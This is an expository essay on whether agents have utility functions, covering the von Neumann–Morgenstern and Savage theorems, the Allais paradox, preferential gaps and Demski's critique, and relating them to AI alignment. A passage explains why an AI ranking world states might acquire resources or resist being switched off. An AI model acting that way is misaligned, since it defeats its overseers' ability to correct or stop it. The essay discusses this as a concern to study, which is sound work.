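# Do agents have utility functions, and what follows for AI alignment?

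## What it means to say that an agent has a utility function

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires bear on choice, and economists use it to model how people and firms behave. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act. Usually that means a person, but researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, apply the idea to machines as well. A well-known argument in that field has the premise that a sufficiently advanced AI will have a utility function and the conclusion that such an AI will be hard to control. How good the argument is depends partly on what "has a utility function" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways.

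### Preferences, lotteries and numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a woman choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Decision theorists start with how she compares the options in pairs. If she finds Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, but not the reverse, she strictly prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent between them. Together, all her comparisons of this kind make up her preference relation.

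Suppose an agent strictly prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three increasing numbers, assigned to Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in that order, represent this ranking, so 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 2 and 100. The numbers represent only the order, so Bangkok might be almost as good as Cardiff for the agent, or barely better than Amsterdam.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the distances. They used lotteries, meaning options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. Offer the woman a choice between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that sends her either to Cardiff or to Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the two. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Give Amsterdam the utility 0 and Cardiff the utility 1. Bangkok then gets 3/4, the same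 as the expected utility of the ticket, which is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(ticket) = 1/4 × u(Amsterdam) + 3/4 × u(Cardiff) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

If she had been indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, Bangkok would have had a utility of 0.1. She would have thought Bangkok only slightly better than Amsterdam, since a small chance of Cardiff would have been enough to match it.

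The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, still three quarters of the way up. An agent maximises expected utility if it always takes an option whose probability-weighted average utility is at least as high as that of any other option open to it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist exactly when an agent's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. One of them, completeness, requires that the agent can compare any two options, which is a stronger assumption than it looks.

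### The sweetening test

An agent can lack a strict preference between two options in two ways. It can be indifferent, or it can have a preferential gap, which means it finds neither option at least as good as the other. The two can be hard to distinguish from behavior, since the agent may pick at random in both cases. Slightly improving one option can reveal the difference, because an indifferent agent will then prefer the improved option, while an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference.

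An agent who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or may have a preferential gap. Most people are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If one pot gains an eleventh bill, everybody who likes money prefers it, and if it loses a bill instead, they prefer the other. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album she lost years ago may also prefer neither, but she may still prefer neither even if a dollar is added to either one. If so, she has a preferential gap rather than indifference, because a small improvement to one side does not settle the choice.

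No single utility function can describe her. If it gave the egg and the album the same number, it would have to give the egg plus a dollar a higher number than the album, because she strictly prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. She would then prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it gave the egg and the album different numbers, she would prefer one to the other. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody concludes that someone torn between careers in law and philosophy likewise has no utility function to represent their preferences, and so no quantity whose expectation they could maximise. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, explain how such a gap in preferences can arise. In their example, law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling, but the chooser has no exact rate at which to trade money against fulfilment, so these considerations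 don't settle which career to prefer.

A single choice is poor evidence of whether a person had a preference, was indifferent, or had neither attitude. Someone who sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, and keeps doing so after the dollar appears, is behaving in a way that indifference does not explain. The argument that anyone who chooses must have had a preference or been indifferent has some force for economists who take preferences to be nothing more than choices. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, completeness holds automatically as long as the agent has to choose something. But most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, and many of them see nothing irrational in having no judgement about some pairs. Francis and Gustafsson, however, call it far from clear that rationality permits such gaps.

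Preferential gaps also cause problems when outcomes depend on chance. Doody discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds a voucher for a ski holiday and which holds one for a beach holiday. The chooser has a preferential gap between the holidays, and adding $20 to either would not make her prefer it. Somebody now adds $20 to one of the boxes. That box gives her the same chance of each holiday as the other, plus $20, which seems to be a decisive reason to take it. Yet however the coin landed, she does not prefer what is in the $20 box to what is in the other. Some philosophers conclude that she may take either. Francis and Gustafsson argue that she has to take the money, using the example of the two careers. They compare a gamble in which a coin decides between law and poetry with one that swaps heads and tails and adds a dollar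 to each salary. The two gambles are equally good for fulfilment and the second is better for pay, so everything the chooser cares about either favours the second or is neutral. An agent with no utility function can therefore still have reasons that settle some of its choices, though theorists disagree about which ones.

### Pleasure, welfare and reward

The word "utility" is easy to misread because, until the early twentieth century, most writers used it for a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of modern utilitarianism, leaned towards the view that pleasure and pain are both what motivates people and what matters morally, so they had little reason to separate two meanings of the word. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Utility* distinguishes welfare, or how well someone's life goes, from the meaning decision theory needs,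 which is whatever moves the agent to act. That can include a sense of duty, a craving, or a picture of the kind of person one would like to be.

Schwarz's examples include a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save his comrades. The death has higher utility for him than the alternative, but nobody would say it is good for him. Likewise, a person in an abusive relationship may do exactly what she most wants, such as pleasing her partner, while her interests suffer. We can call her a utility maximiser without endorsing her desires.

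The numbers in a utility function also don't measure how much anyone enjoys an outcome. Two travellers can have the same utility function, both ranking Cardiff first and treating Bangkok as equal to a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, even if one loves Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

With AI systems, people are more likely to confuse utility with reward. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a system by trial and error. A reward function scores what the system does, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The reward function is therefore a training tool, and the trained system may not pursue what it scores, if the system pursues anything at all. Suppose engineers give a delivery robot a point whenever it brings a parcel to a green door, and every door in the training building with a customer behind it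 happens to be green. Training could produce a robot that seeks out customers or one that seeks out green doors, and both robots would earn the same points. The engineers would see the difference only in a building where some customers' doors were another colour.

*Utility Functions*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, instead distinguishes utility from "mere reward" by consistency. Under its definition, an agent has a utility function only if it always prefers higher-utility outcomes, with no inconsistencies that others could exploit. Individual humans don't meet that standard, as the page acknowledges. Consistency is a real difference between utility and reward, but the robot example shows that it can't be the only difference. A robot that sought green doors with perfect consistency would still not be pursuing what its trainers were trying to reward.

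### Three readings of the claim

On the as-if reading, an agent has a utility function if such a function can summarise its preferences or choices, even if nothing in the agent computes the numbers. An observer used a stack of tickets to arrive at the figure of 3/4 for Bangkok, and the traveller may never have thought of a number. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls this interpretation behaviouristic and describes it as typical of economists, whereas philosophers typically regard utilities as psychologically real. Okasha concludes that the psychological interpretation is better for describing what agents do, but that theorists need the behaviouristic one to say what agents ought to do.

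Critics object that the as-if reading explains nothing. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out the argument that if utility merely measures preference, and choice merely reveals preference, then utility cannot tell anyone what caused a choice and offers little guidance in new situations. Saying "She went to Cardiff because Cardiff had the highest utility" would only restate that she chose Cardiff. Not everyone thinks this counts against the economists' models. Thoma (2021) argues in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* that even people who want to explain choices in the everyday way, by beliefs and desires, should interpret the preferences in these models behaviourally.

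The internal reading is stricter, because it requires a quantity represented inside the agent that causes its choices. A conventional chess program clearly meets this requirement, since it computes a score for the positions it could reach and plays the move that leads to the best one. People are a less clear case. Schwarz argues that a person's motives must somehow combine into one overall ranking, because in the end she can perform only one act. But Schwarz is also willing to suppose that 23 separate factors, exciting and inhibiting each other, produce that ranking, and would model the whole network with a single function. On this view the function describes something real about the person's motives, though no part of her brain need hold the number. Having to act does not by itself show that the ranking is complete, as the examples of the egg and the album show. Schwarz also concedes that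 the precision of the numbers is an idealisation.

On the world-state reading, an agent with a utility function ranks complete states of the world and acts to bring about higher-ranked ones. This reading is motivated by the idea that desires are about how things are. Schwarz points out that somebody who wants tea wants to drink it, and a certificate of ownership for a cup locked in a safe would not help. The states have to be complete because a partial description may leave out something that matters. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so "I drink lemonade" is too coarse to have a fixed utility. The description has to include the weather, perhaps the company, and so on until it covers everything the agent cares about, and the limit of that process is a description of the whole world.

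An agent can have a utility function on one reading but not on another. The chess program has an internal score, but that score ranks only positions on a board, not states of the wider world. A theorist can also write an agent's own conduct into the outcomes, so that "the report goes out and I lied in it" counts as a different outcome from "the report goes out and I told the truth". A person who simply minds lying can then have a utility function on the as-if reading, even though she isn't necessarily steering the world towards anything.

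None of the three senses of having a utility function implies that an outcome is good. In expected utility theory, "value" is short for value according to the agent. Doody says that being torn between two careers is a state of mind, not a fact about how the careers compare. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, is concerned with how things themselves compare, for instance whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, and holds that two things can be "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equally good. The philosopher Boot thinks that the small-improvement cases show only that some things are incomparable. Chang and Boot disagree about value itself, regardless of who is choosing. The claim that such value exists independently of any agent is a further, moral one, and an agent could have a utility function in any of the three senses whether or not it is true.

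The distinction between these readings matters to alignment researchers because they want to predict what a powerful AI would do in situations where nobody has yet observed it. The as-if reading helps very little with this. Schwarz observes that no pattern of behaviour can by itself violate expected utility maximisation, since one can always attribute to the agent a basic desire to behave in exactly that way. Even a machine that did nothing would qualify. If the internal reading is true of a system, researchers can look for the utility function inside it, may be able to alter it, and have some reason to expect the system to pursue the same aims in unfamiliar situations. The world-state reading causes alarm because an agent trying to move the whole world towards some favoured state will find resources useful, and will usually do better if it keeps running, almost whatever that state is. Researchers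 call acquiring resources and staying in operation instrumental goals, and these goals are the reason to worry that an AI might gather power or resist being switched off. An argument that establishes a utility function only in the as-if sense does not yet support that worry.

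## How preferences are turned into a utility function

Representation theorems show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, some utility function fits them.

### Numbers for a ranking

The simplest of these theorems covers a finite list of options and does not involve chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a utility function can represent an agent's ranking of these options if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. A complete ranking compares every pair of options, which the woman with the egg and the album did not do. In a transitive ranking, if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok and Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.

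Complete and transitive preferences over a finite list of options can be turned into a utility function by counting. Each option gets one point for every option on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. A traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam gives them 3, 2 and 1 points. If she finds Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, transitivity ensures that Bangkok earns every point that Amsterdam earns, so its score can't be lower. If she strictly prefers Bangkok, its score is higher, because it also earns a point for being at least as good as itself, which Amsterdam does not earn. Completeness ensures that she can compare every pair of cities, so the argument covers them all. Without transitivity, the method can fail. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff, no utility function can represent those preferences,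 because Cardiff's number would have to be higher than itself.

Not everyone accepts transitivity. A buyer might compare cars A and B by their speed, B and C by their safety, and A and C by their looks, because those are the features that strike her in each comparison. Philosophers such as Larry Temkin see no reason why three such judgements should be transitive. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car shouldn't depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison changes how the buyer sees the car, the description should include that change.

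Richard Jeffrey proposed a weaker requirement than completeness, and most decision theorists have followed him. An agent may have preferential gaps, as long as they could be filled without breaking transitivity or any other rule of rational preference. The owner of the egg could fill hers by deciding that she prefers the album to the egg plus a dollar, or the egg to the album plus a dollar. These decisions would lead to different utility functions, and she has neither function until she decides.

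Any renumbering that keeps the order represents a ranking equally well, so it makes no sense to average the numbers. Suppose one coin toss decides between options numbered 2 and 4, and another between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss seems better. But if 5 is the highest number on the list, we can change it to 10 without changing the agent's ranking. The averages are then 3 and 5, so the second toss seems better.

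### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained numbers that can be averaged by asking more of the agent. Their theorem, from 1944, concerns an agent with preferences over all lotteries on some finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. The agent treats a lottery of that nested kind as equivalent to a simple one with the same overall chances. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the axioms are:

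- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
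- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a p chance of L and otherwise N is at least as good as a p chance of M and otherwise N, for any third lottery N and any p above zero.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u on outcomes.

The proof constructs the utility function, and an example with four cities shows most of the steps. Suppose another traveller ranks Cardiff first and Amsterdam last. We set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. By continuity, she finds some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of Cardiff, then u(Bangkok) = 0.7. If the equivalent gamble for Dublin gives a 40% chance of Cardiff, then u(Dublin) = 0.4.

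Now offer her Dublin for certain, or a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. She has told us nothing about this choice, but if she satisfies the axioms she must take Dublin. Bangkok is as good to her as a 70% chance of Cardiff, so by independence she can swap one for the other inside the coin toss without making it better or worse. The toss then gives her half of a 70% chance of Cardiff, which is 35%, and otherwise Amsterdam. Dublin is worth a 40% chance of Cardiff. The tickets with 40% and 35% differ only in a 5% slice, where one gives Cardiff and the other gives Amsterdam, so by independence again she prefers the 40% ticket. Transitivity links the steps, and she prefers Dublin to the toss. Averaging the utilities gives the same answer faster:

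EU(toss) = 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.35, which is less than u(Dublin) = 0.4

A few measured indifferences are therefore enough to predict every other choice she would make among lotteries over the same outcomes. This prediction depends on the axioms holding for lotteries that nobody has yet offered her.

Anyone who would refuse a gamble between death and $10, however small the chance of death, seems to violate continuity. Many people think they would refuse, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which is the same kind of gamble. Infinite value is a harder problem. Suppose eternal life with God is infinitely good, as Pascal did in his wager. Then a ticket that gives any chance of eternal life, and Amsterdam otherwise, is better than Bangkok, while a ticket that gives no chance of it is just Amsterdam. No ticket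 is exactly as good as Bangkok, so Bangkok can't be given a number. The theorem covers only agents for whom no outcome is infinitely good or bad compared with the others.

### What the scale measures

Moving Amsterdam to 10 and Cardiff to 60 would put Bangkok at 45 and Dublin at 30, and the coin toss, at 27.5, would still lose to Dublin. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences over lotteries, the other functions that do so are exactly those of the form

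u′ = a × u + b, where a is positive

The constant a changes the size of the unit and b moves the zero point, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Other changes alter the preferences, even if they keep the cities in the same order. For example, squaring the original numbers gives Dublin 0.16 and Bangkok 0.49. The coin toss would then have an expected utility of 0.245 and be preferred to Dublin.

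So only some comparisons between utilities are meaningful. For this traveller, the step from Amsterdam up to Dublin (0.4) is larger than the step from Dublin up to Bangkok (0.3), and it stays larger on every permissible scale. But whether Bangkok is "almost twice as good as Dublin" depends on the scale. It is true when their utilities are 0.7 and 0.4, and false when they are 45 and 30. Adding her utilities to another traveller's doesn't give a meaningful total either, because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary.

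### Allais's lotteries

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices to which many people give answers that fit no utility function over sums of money. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version somebody draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random, and the prizes are these:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
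| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2, the certain $2,400, over L1. Many of the same people choose L3, a 33% chance of $2,500, over L4, a 34% chance of $2,400.

To see the conflict, set u($0) = 0 and u($2,500) = 1, and write x for the utility of $2,400. Preferring L2 to L1 requires

x > 0.33 + 0.66x, so 0.34x > 0.33, so x > 0.97 (more exactly, 33/34)

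Preferring L3 to L4 requires

0.33 > 0.34x, so x < 33/34

No value of x fits both preferences, because x would have to be both above and below 33/34. This is true however cautious the person is about money, since x could have been anything between 0 and 1. The preferences violate the independence axiom. L1 and L2 give the same prize on tickets 35 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. If we ignore those tickets, as independence requires, L1 becomes identical to L3 and L2 to L4, so anyone who prefers L2 to L1 should also prefer L4 to L3.

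People who choose L2 and L3 usually have a reason. L1 risks leaving them with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for sure, and a slightly larger prize doesn't justify that risk. Neither L3 nor L4 guarantees a prize, so accepting an extra 1% chance of nothing in exchange for a larger prize seems reasonable. On this defence, how bad it is to draw ticket 1 depends on what the other tickets would have paid.

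A defender of expected utility can account for this reason by describing the outcomes more finely. For example, "$0 after turning down a certain $2,400" may be a worse outcome than plain "$0". If it has a utility of −1 and $2,400 has a utility of 0.96, L1 comes to −0.01 + 0.33 + 0.6336 = 0.9536, just below L2 at 0.96, while L3 at 0.33 still beats L4 at 0.3264. The pattern of choices then maximises expected utility. But as Schwarz noted, the same method can fit any pattern, and then independence rules nothing out. The finer description is accurate if the person really does feel the regret, but it doesn't help predict her next choice if a theorist adds it only to save the theory.

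Other theorists give up independence. Lara Buchak's 2013 theory, which allows for risk aversion, has its own representation theorem, and Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, cites the theory as yielding the intuitive preferences in some cases like this. Another response is that people who choose L2 and L3 have made a mistake. This view has some appeal because independence seems compelling in the abstract, but many who find it compelling still see nothing irrational in Allais's pattern.

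Expected utility theory describes people poorly. Meacham and Weisberg's *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011) cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 finding that subjects reliably violate independence in problems like Allais's, and experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic which suggest that people habitually violate transitivity too. It adds that many of us would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. One could defend the theory by saying that the shopper gets a special pleasure from a large percentage discount. Meacham and Weisberg answer that if utility has to absorb every bias, impulse and habit, it becomes merely whatever is left of preference after subtracting belief.

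### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent knows the probabilities of the outcomes. A cook deciding whether to crack a possibly rotten egg into her omelette doesn't. If she adds the egg, she will have a large omelette if it is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. If she leaves it out, she will have a small omelette either way. Her choice reflects both a belief and a desire, so if she adds the egg, she may be confident that it is fresh, or she may think it quite likely to be rotten and hardly mind a ruined omelette.

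Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to separate an agent's probabilities from her utilities, given enough choices. His theory has states of the world, which the agent can't control and may be unsure about (the egg is fresh, the egg is rotten), and outcomes, which are what she cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state. Savage proved that if her preferences over acts satisfy his six axioms, exactly one probability function over states, paired with a utility function over outcomes, represents her preferences as maximising expected utility. As before, the zero and unit of the utility function are arbitrary.

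Savage derived the probabilities from preferences between bets. If someone can win a prize either if it rains tomorrow or if a coin lands heads, and she strictly prefers to bet on rain, she thinks rain is more likely than heads. Savage took this as the definition of thinking one event more likely than another, and one of his axioms is that changing the prize must not change which event she prefers to bet on. Comparing rain with sequences of coin tosses turns these preferences into numbers. Three tosses have eight possible sequences, and if she doesn't care which of them carries the prize, she treats them as equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any five of the sequences, but would rather bet on any six of them than on rain, her probability for rain is between 5/8 and 6/8. More tosses narrow this range as far as one likes. Another of Savage's axioms ensures that the states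 can be divided finely enough for this. Once he had the probabilities, Savage could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to derive the utilities.

Savage's counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the preference between them should depend only on the other states. Allais's pattern violates this principle for the same reason it violates independence, if each lottery ticket is treated as a state.

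Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and some of these acts are absurd. One gives a walker a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. More detailed outcomes create more absurd acts, but the detail is needed because Savage also requires an outcome to be equally desirable in whatever state it occurs. Once "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the agent must have a preference about an act that delivers it on a cold day. The finer description that made Allais's choosers consistent with expected utility creates the same problem, since some act must now yield "$0 after turning down a certain $2,400" when there was no certain $2,400 to turn down.

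Savage's method also requires the theorist to know some of the agent's beliefs in advance. Consider a smoker deciding whether to quit, and take the states to be a long life and a short one. She enjoys smoking, so she would rather smoke whether her life is long or short. Reasoning state by state, she should smoke. This is wrong because smoking makes the short life more likely. Savage would have to choose states that her decision does not affect, such as how her body is disposed to react to tobacco. But to pick those states, the theorist must already know which facts she believes are independent of what she does, and the method was supposed to infer her beliefs from her preferences. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker avoided these problems with a theorem about propositions instead of acts, but their axioms do not fix a unique probability function.

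### Whether the numbers are in the agent

All of these theorems establish that a function exists, so they show that the agent has a utility function only in the as-if sense. A machine that answered from a list of choices copied from an expected utility maximiser would give the same answers as the maximiser to every question on the list, without storing any utilities. Meacham and Weisberg make the point with a bank machine, which we can represent as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

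In their more elaborate case, Sherlock Holmes begins as an expected utility maximiser. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his behaviour, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, but he still chooses what keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, though they no longer describe his beliefs and desires. One might object that this is impossible, since a desire that never influences what someone prefers is hardly a desire. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection adds a psychological assumption to the theorem, one they say the theorem's users need and have not justified. The case is far-fetched, but the reply seems right as a matter of logic.

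Meacham and Weisberg also ask what kind of assumption could link the numbers derived from people's preferences to their actual beliefs and desires. If the assumption is that the numbers describe those beliefs and desires accurately, experiments like Kahneman and Tversky's count against it. If it is only that the numbers are roughly right, rival theories such as prospect theory fit people better at the same level of detail. A conditional claim is weaker, saying only that if someone did satisfy the axioms, the numbers would describe her mind. This version bears on advanced AI, since such a system might satisfy axioms that people don't. Meacham and Weisberg object that an agent could satisfy the axioms in many ways. It might have probabilistic beliefs and combine them with its desires by some rule other than expected utility, or its beliefs and desires might not be numerical at all.

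The remaining option is to make it true by definition, so that "utility" just means whatever number the theorem assigns. Then only agents that satisfy the axioms have utilities, and they automatically maximise their expected utility. Easwaran also complains that "choose the option with the highest expected utility" would no longer be advice that somebody could ignore. Allais thought that utility was a real psychological quantity. Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi took the as-if reading, and the definition may be good enough for their purposes.

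Savage's claim to have found the agent's one probability function is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose a farmer is indifferent between receiving $10 if there is a drought and $20 if there isn't, and that she trades off small sums in this proportion generally. On Savage's method she gives drought a probability of 2/3. But perhaps she gives it a probability of 1/2, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her in a drought, when her crop has failed. For a bet that pays x dollars in a drought and y dollars otherwise, the two accounts give

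2/3 × x + 1/3 × y  and  1/2 × 2x + 1/2 × y = x + 1/2 × y

The amount on the right is always one and a half times the amount on the left, so both accounts rank all such bets in the same order. Her choices among them therefore can't show whether she expects a drought or dreads one. Savage gets a unique answer by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Meacham and Weisberg note that this arguably isn't true of people. Making the drought part of the outcomes would bring back the absurd acts, such as one that pays $10 after a crop failure in a year when the crop did not fail.

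Inferring an AI system's aims from its behaviour poses a similar problem. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a delivery drone with a friendly goal and a map that mislabels a highway as the customer's address, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. An observer who saw only that delivery could equally suppose that the map was accurate and the drone wanted pizzas on the highway. Correcting the map and watching again would help, but the farmer's case is worse because the rival accounts agree about every bet she could be offered in dollars.

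Beliefs need not even obey the laws of probability to fit the preferences. Meacham and Weisberg take an agent's probability p for each event and replace it with

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2

with an infinite value where p is 1. An impossible event now gets −1, a fair coin's landing heads gets 0, and an event with probability 3/4 gets 2. These numbers break every axiom of probability, but they put events in the same order, so an agent who had them could prefer to stake a prize on the same events as before. She could even agree with the original agent about all lotteries, provided she weighted each outcome by 1 − 1/(f + 2), which turns f back into p, instead of by f itself. She would not be multiplying her degrees of belief by her utilities, and no choice would give her away.

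Lyle Zynda, who raised this kind of objection in 2000, concluded that the rival sets of numbers describe the same state of mind. On his view, only what the sets have in common is real, such as that the agent thinks rain more likely than snow. "Rain is 0.5 more likely than snow" would be an artefact of the notation, like the 0 for Amsterdam. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much, because we couldn't say that someone thinks one thing much more likely than another, or that one person is more confident of something than another person is. Such differences seem to affect how easily we choose. If you had to stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien, you wouldn't need to think, but you might hesitate if the choice were between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

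### Starting from the numbers

Easwaran responds to these problems by reversing the argument. He takes the agent's probabilities and utilities as given and derives what she ought to prefer. Most people already apply the theory this way, and most seem to have understood it this way from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth.

The old justification for maximizing expected utility was that it gives good results in the long run. Over many independent choices, the total utility an agent gets is very likely to be close to the sum of the expected utilities. Easwaran finds this inadequate because a good sequence of choices can contain bad ones, so the argument doesn't justify any single choice, and because no finite sequence guarantees the result. Defenders of the argument would also have to explain why a high probability of doing well is worth more than, say, a guarantee of avoiding the worst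 outcome, and doing so comes close to assuming the principle they want to justify.

His own construction starts with dominance, which says you should prefer an act that does better however things turn out. He then adds cases in which you ought to be indifferent. If you ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then you ought to prefer A to C. Suppose bet A gives 10 units of utility on heads and 4 on tails, while bet C gives 3 on heads and 9 on tails. Neither dominates the other. But heads and tails are equally likely, so it seems you should be indifferent between C and a bet B that swaps its amounts, giving 9 on heads and 3 on tails. A is better than B on both heads and tails, so you should prefer A to C.

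Easwaran adds further indifferences to recover every preference that expected utility theory requires. Someone sympathetic to Buchak can reject some of these indifferences. For instance, expected utility theory requires indifference between 5 units for certain and an even chance of 4 or 6, which a person who thinks it reasonable to avoid risk will not accept. She can still keep the rest of the construction without starting over with new axioms.

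The approach also covers cases that the usual axioms exclude. In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that much when n is even. Weighted by their probabilities, the payoffs are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Rearranging these terms can make them add up to any number, so the game has no expected value. The Altadena game adds a dollar to every payoff. It has no expected value either, but by dominance one should prefer it to the Pasadena game, because it pays a dollar more however the coin falls.

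Easwaran's ordering is incomplete, which he accepts for now. Some of the gaps may close as the theory is developed, without reversing any earlier verdict. Others may be permanent, as when someone has a preferential gap between life in the army and life in the priesthood. His theory therefore doesn't require completeness, which von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage all had to assume. But he assumes that the agent has a utility function, which their theorems were meant to establish. His theory can be used to work out what an agent with probabilities and utilities should prefer, but it gives no reason to think that any particular agent, human or artificial, has them.

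## Whether utility is a function of the world

The theorems assign numbers to outcomes but don't specify what an outcome is. On the world-state reading, an outcome is a complete state of the world. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) rejects a strict version of this idea, which he calls reductive utility. He keeps probabilities and expected values but denies that the expected values have to come from a function on complete worlds.

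### What reductive utility requires

Under reductive utility, an agent's beliefs are about the possible physical configurations of the universe. A long list of statements about some basic stuff, perhaps quarks or vibrating strings, fixes everything else. No statement on the list follows from the others. Tables and chairs aren't on the list, because anyone who knew where all the particles were could work out where the tables were. Demski allows small exceptions, such as an agent's beliefs about where in the universe it is.

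The utility function takes one of these complete configurations and returns a number. An agent can therefore care about things it will never observe. For example, a mother can want her son to be safe, which is different from wanting to receive letters saying he is. Standard reinforcement learning, by contrast, scores a system only on what it observes.

But a function that receives only facts about particles must compute everything the agent cares about from them. Demski points out that if the agent values beauty, the function must contain a beauty detector. It would have to determine from the positions of some 10²⁵ particles that they form a painting, and then whether the painting is beautiful. An agent that cared about consciousness would likewise need a consciousness detector. As far as anyone knows, people who love paintings have nothing like this in their heads. They recognise a painting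 by looking at it, and people could do this before anyone had heard of atoms. Reductive utility also implies that anyone who knew the complete configuration would know how good it was, which rules out moral facts that don't follow from the physical ones.

The last requirement is that the function be computable, which means that some program can take a description of the world and a margin of error, print a number within that margin of the true utility, and stop. The description may be infinitely long, but the program can read only a finite part of it before stopping. People find this requirement natural because an agent has to use its utility function, and it is hard to see how it could use one it can't compute. Demski doesn't find this argument convincing, and the requirement does seem too strong, since a chess player can judge that one move is better than another without calculating how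 either game would end.

Demski had encountered reductive utility only in conversation, and he admits that he may be attacking a straw man. At least one reader, Ben Pace, held something like it. In a review under the post, Pace recalls reading the post with dread because he had been relying on the view when he explained Bayesian reasoning to others. He also says he can't remember why it matters that utility be computable, so his review is better evidence that people held the rest of the view than that they held this requirement.

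### A button that one can always press tomorrow

Demski's objection to computability uses the procrastination paradox. An agent has a button that it may press on any day. If it ever presses the button, it gets 10 units of utility, and if it never does, it gets −10. On any given day, the agent loses nothing by waiting until the next, but if it always waits, it gets the worst outcome.

We can write the history of this world as an endless string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a press and a 1 for the day of the press. No program can compute the utility of every such history to within one unit. Given the history that consists only of zeros, such a program would have to stop and print a number close to −10 after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. It would print the same number for a history with a thousand zeros followed by a 1, because it would read the same thousand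 digits, but the correct answer for that history is 10. The same problem arises however many digits the program reads before it stops.

If we add a digit to the front of the history that is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it doesn't, the program needs to read only that digit. But the history is then no longer a list of independent physical facts, which is what reductive utility was supposed to start from. The later digits determine the first one, so it isn't a basic fact about the world, and some strings, such as a 1 followed by nothing but zeros, describe no possible world.

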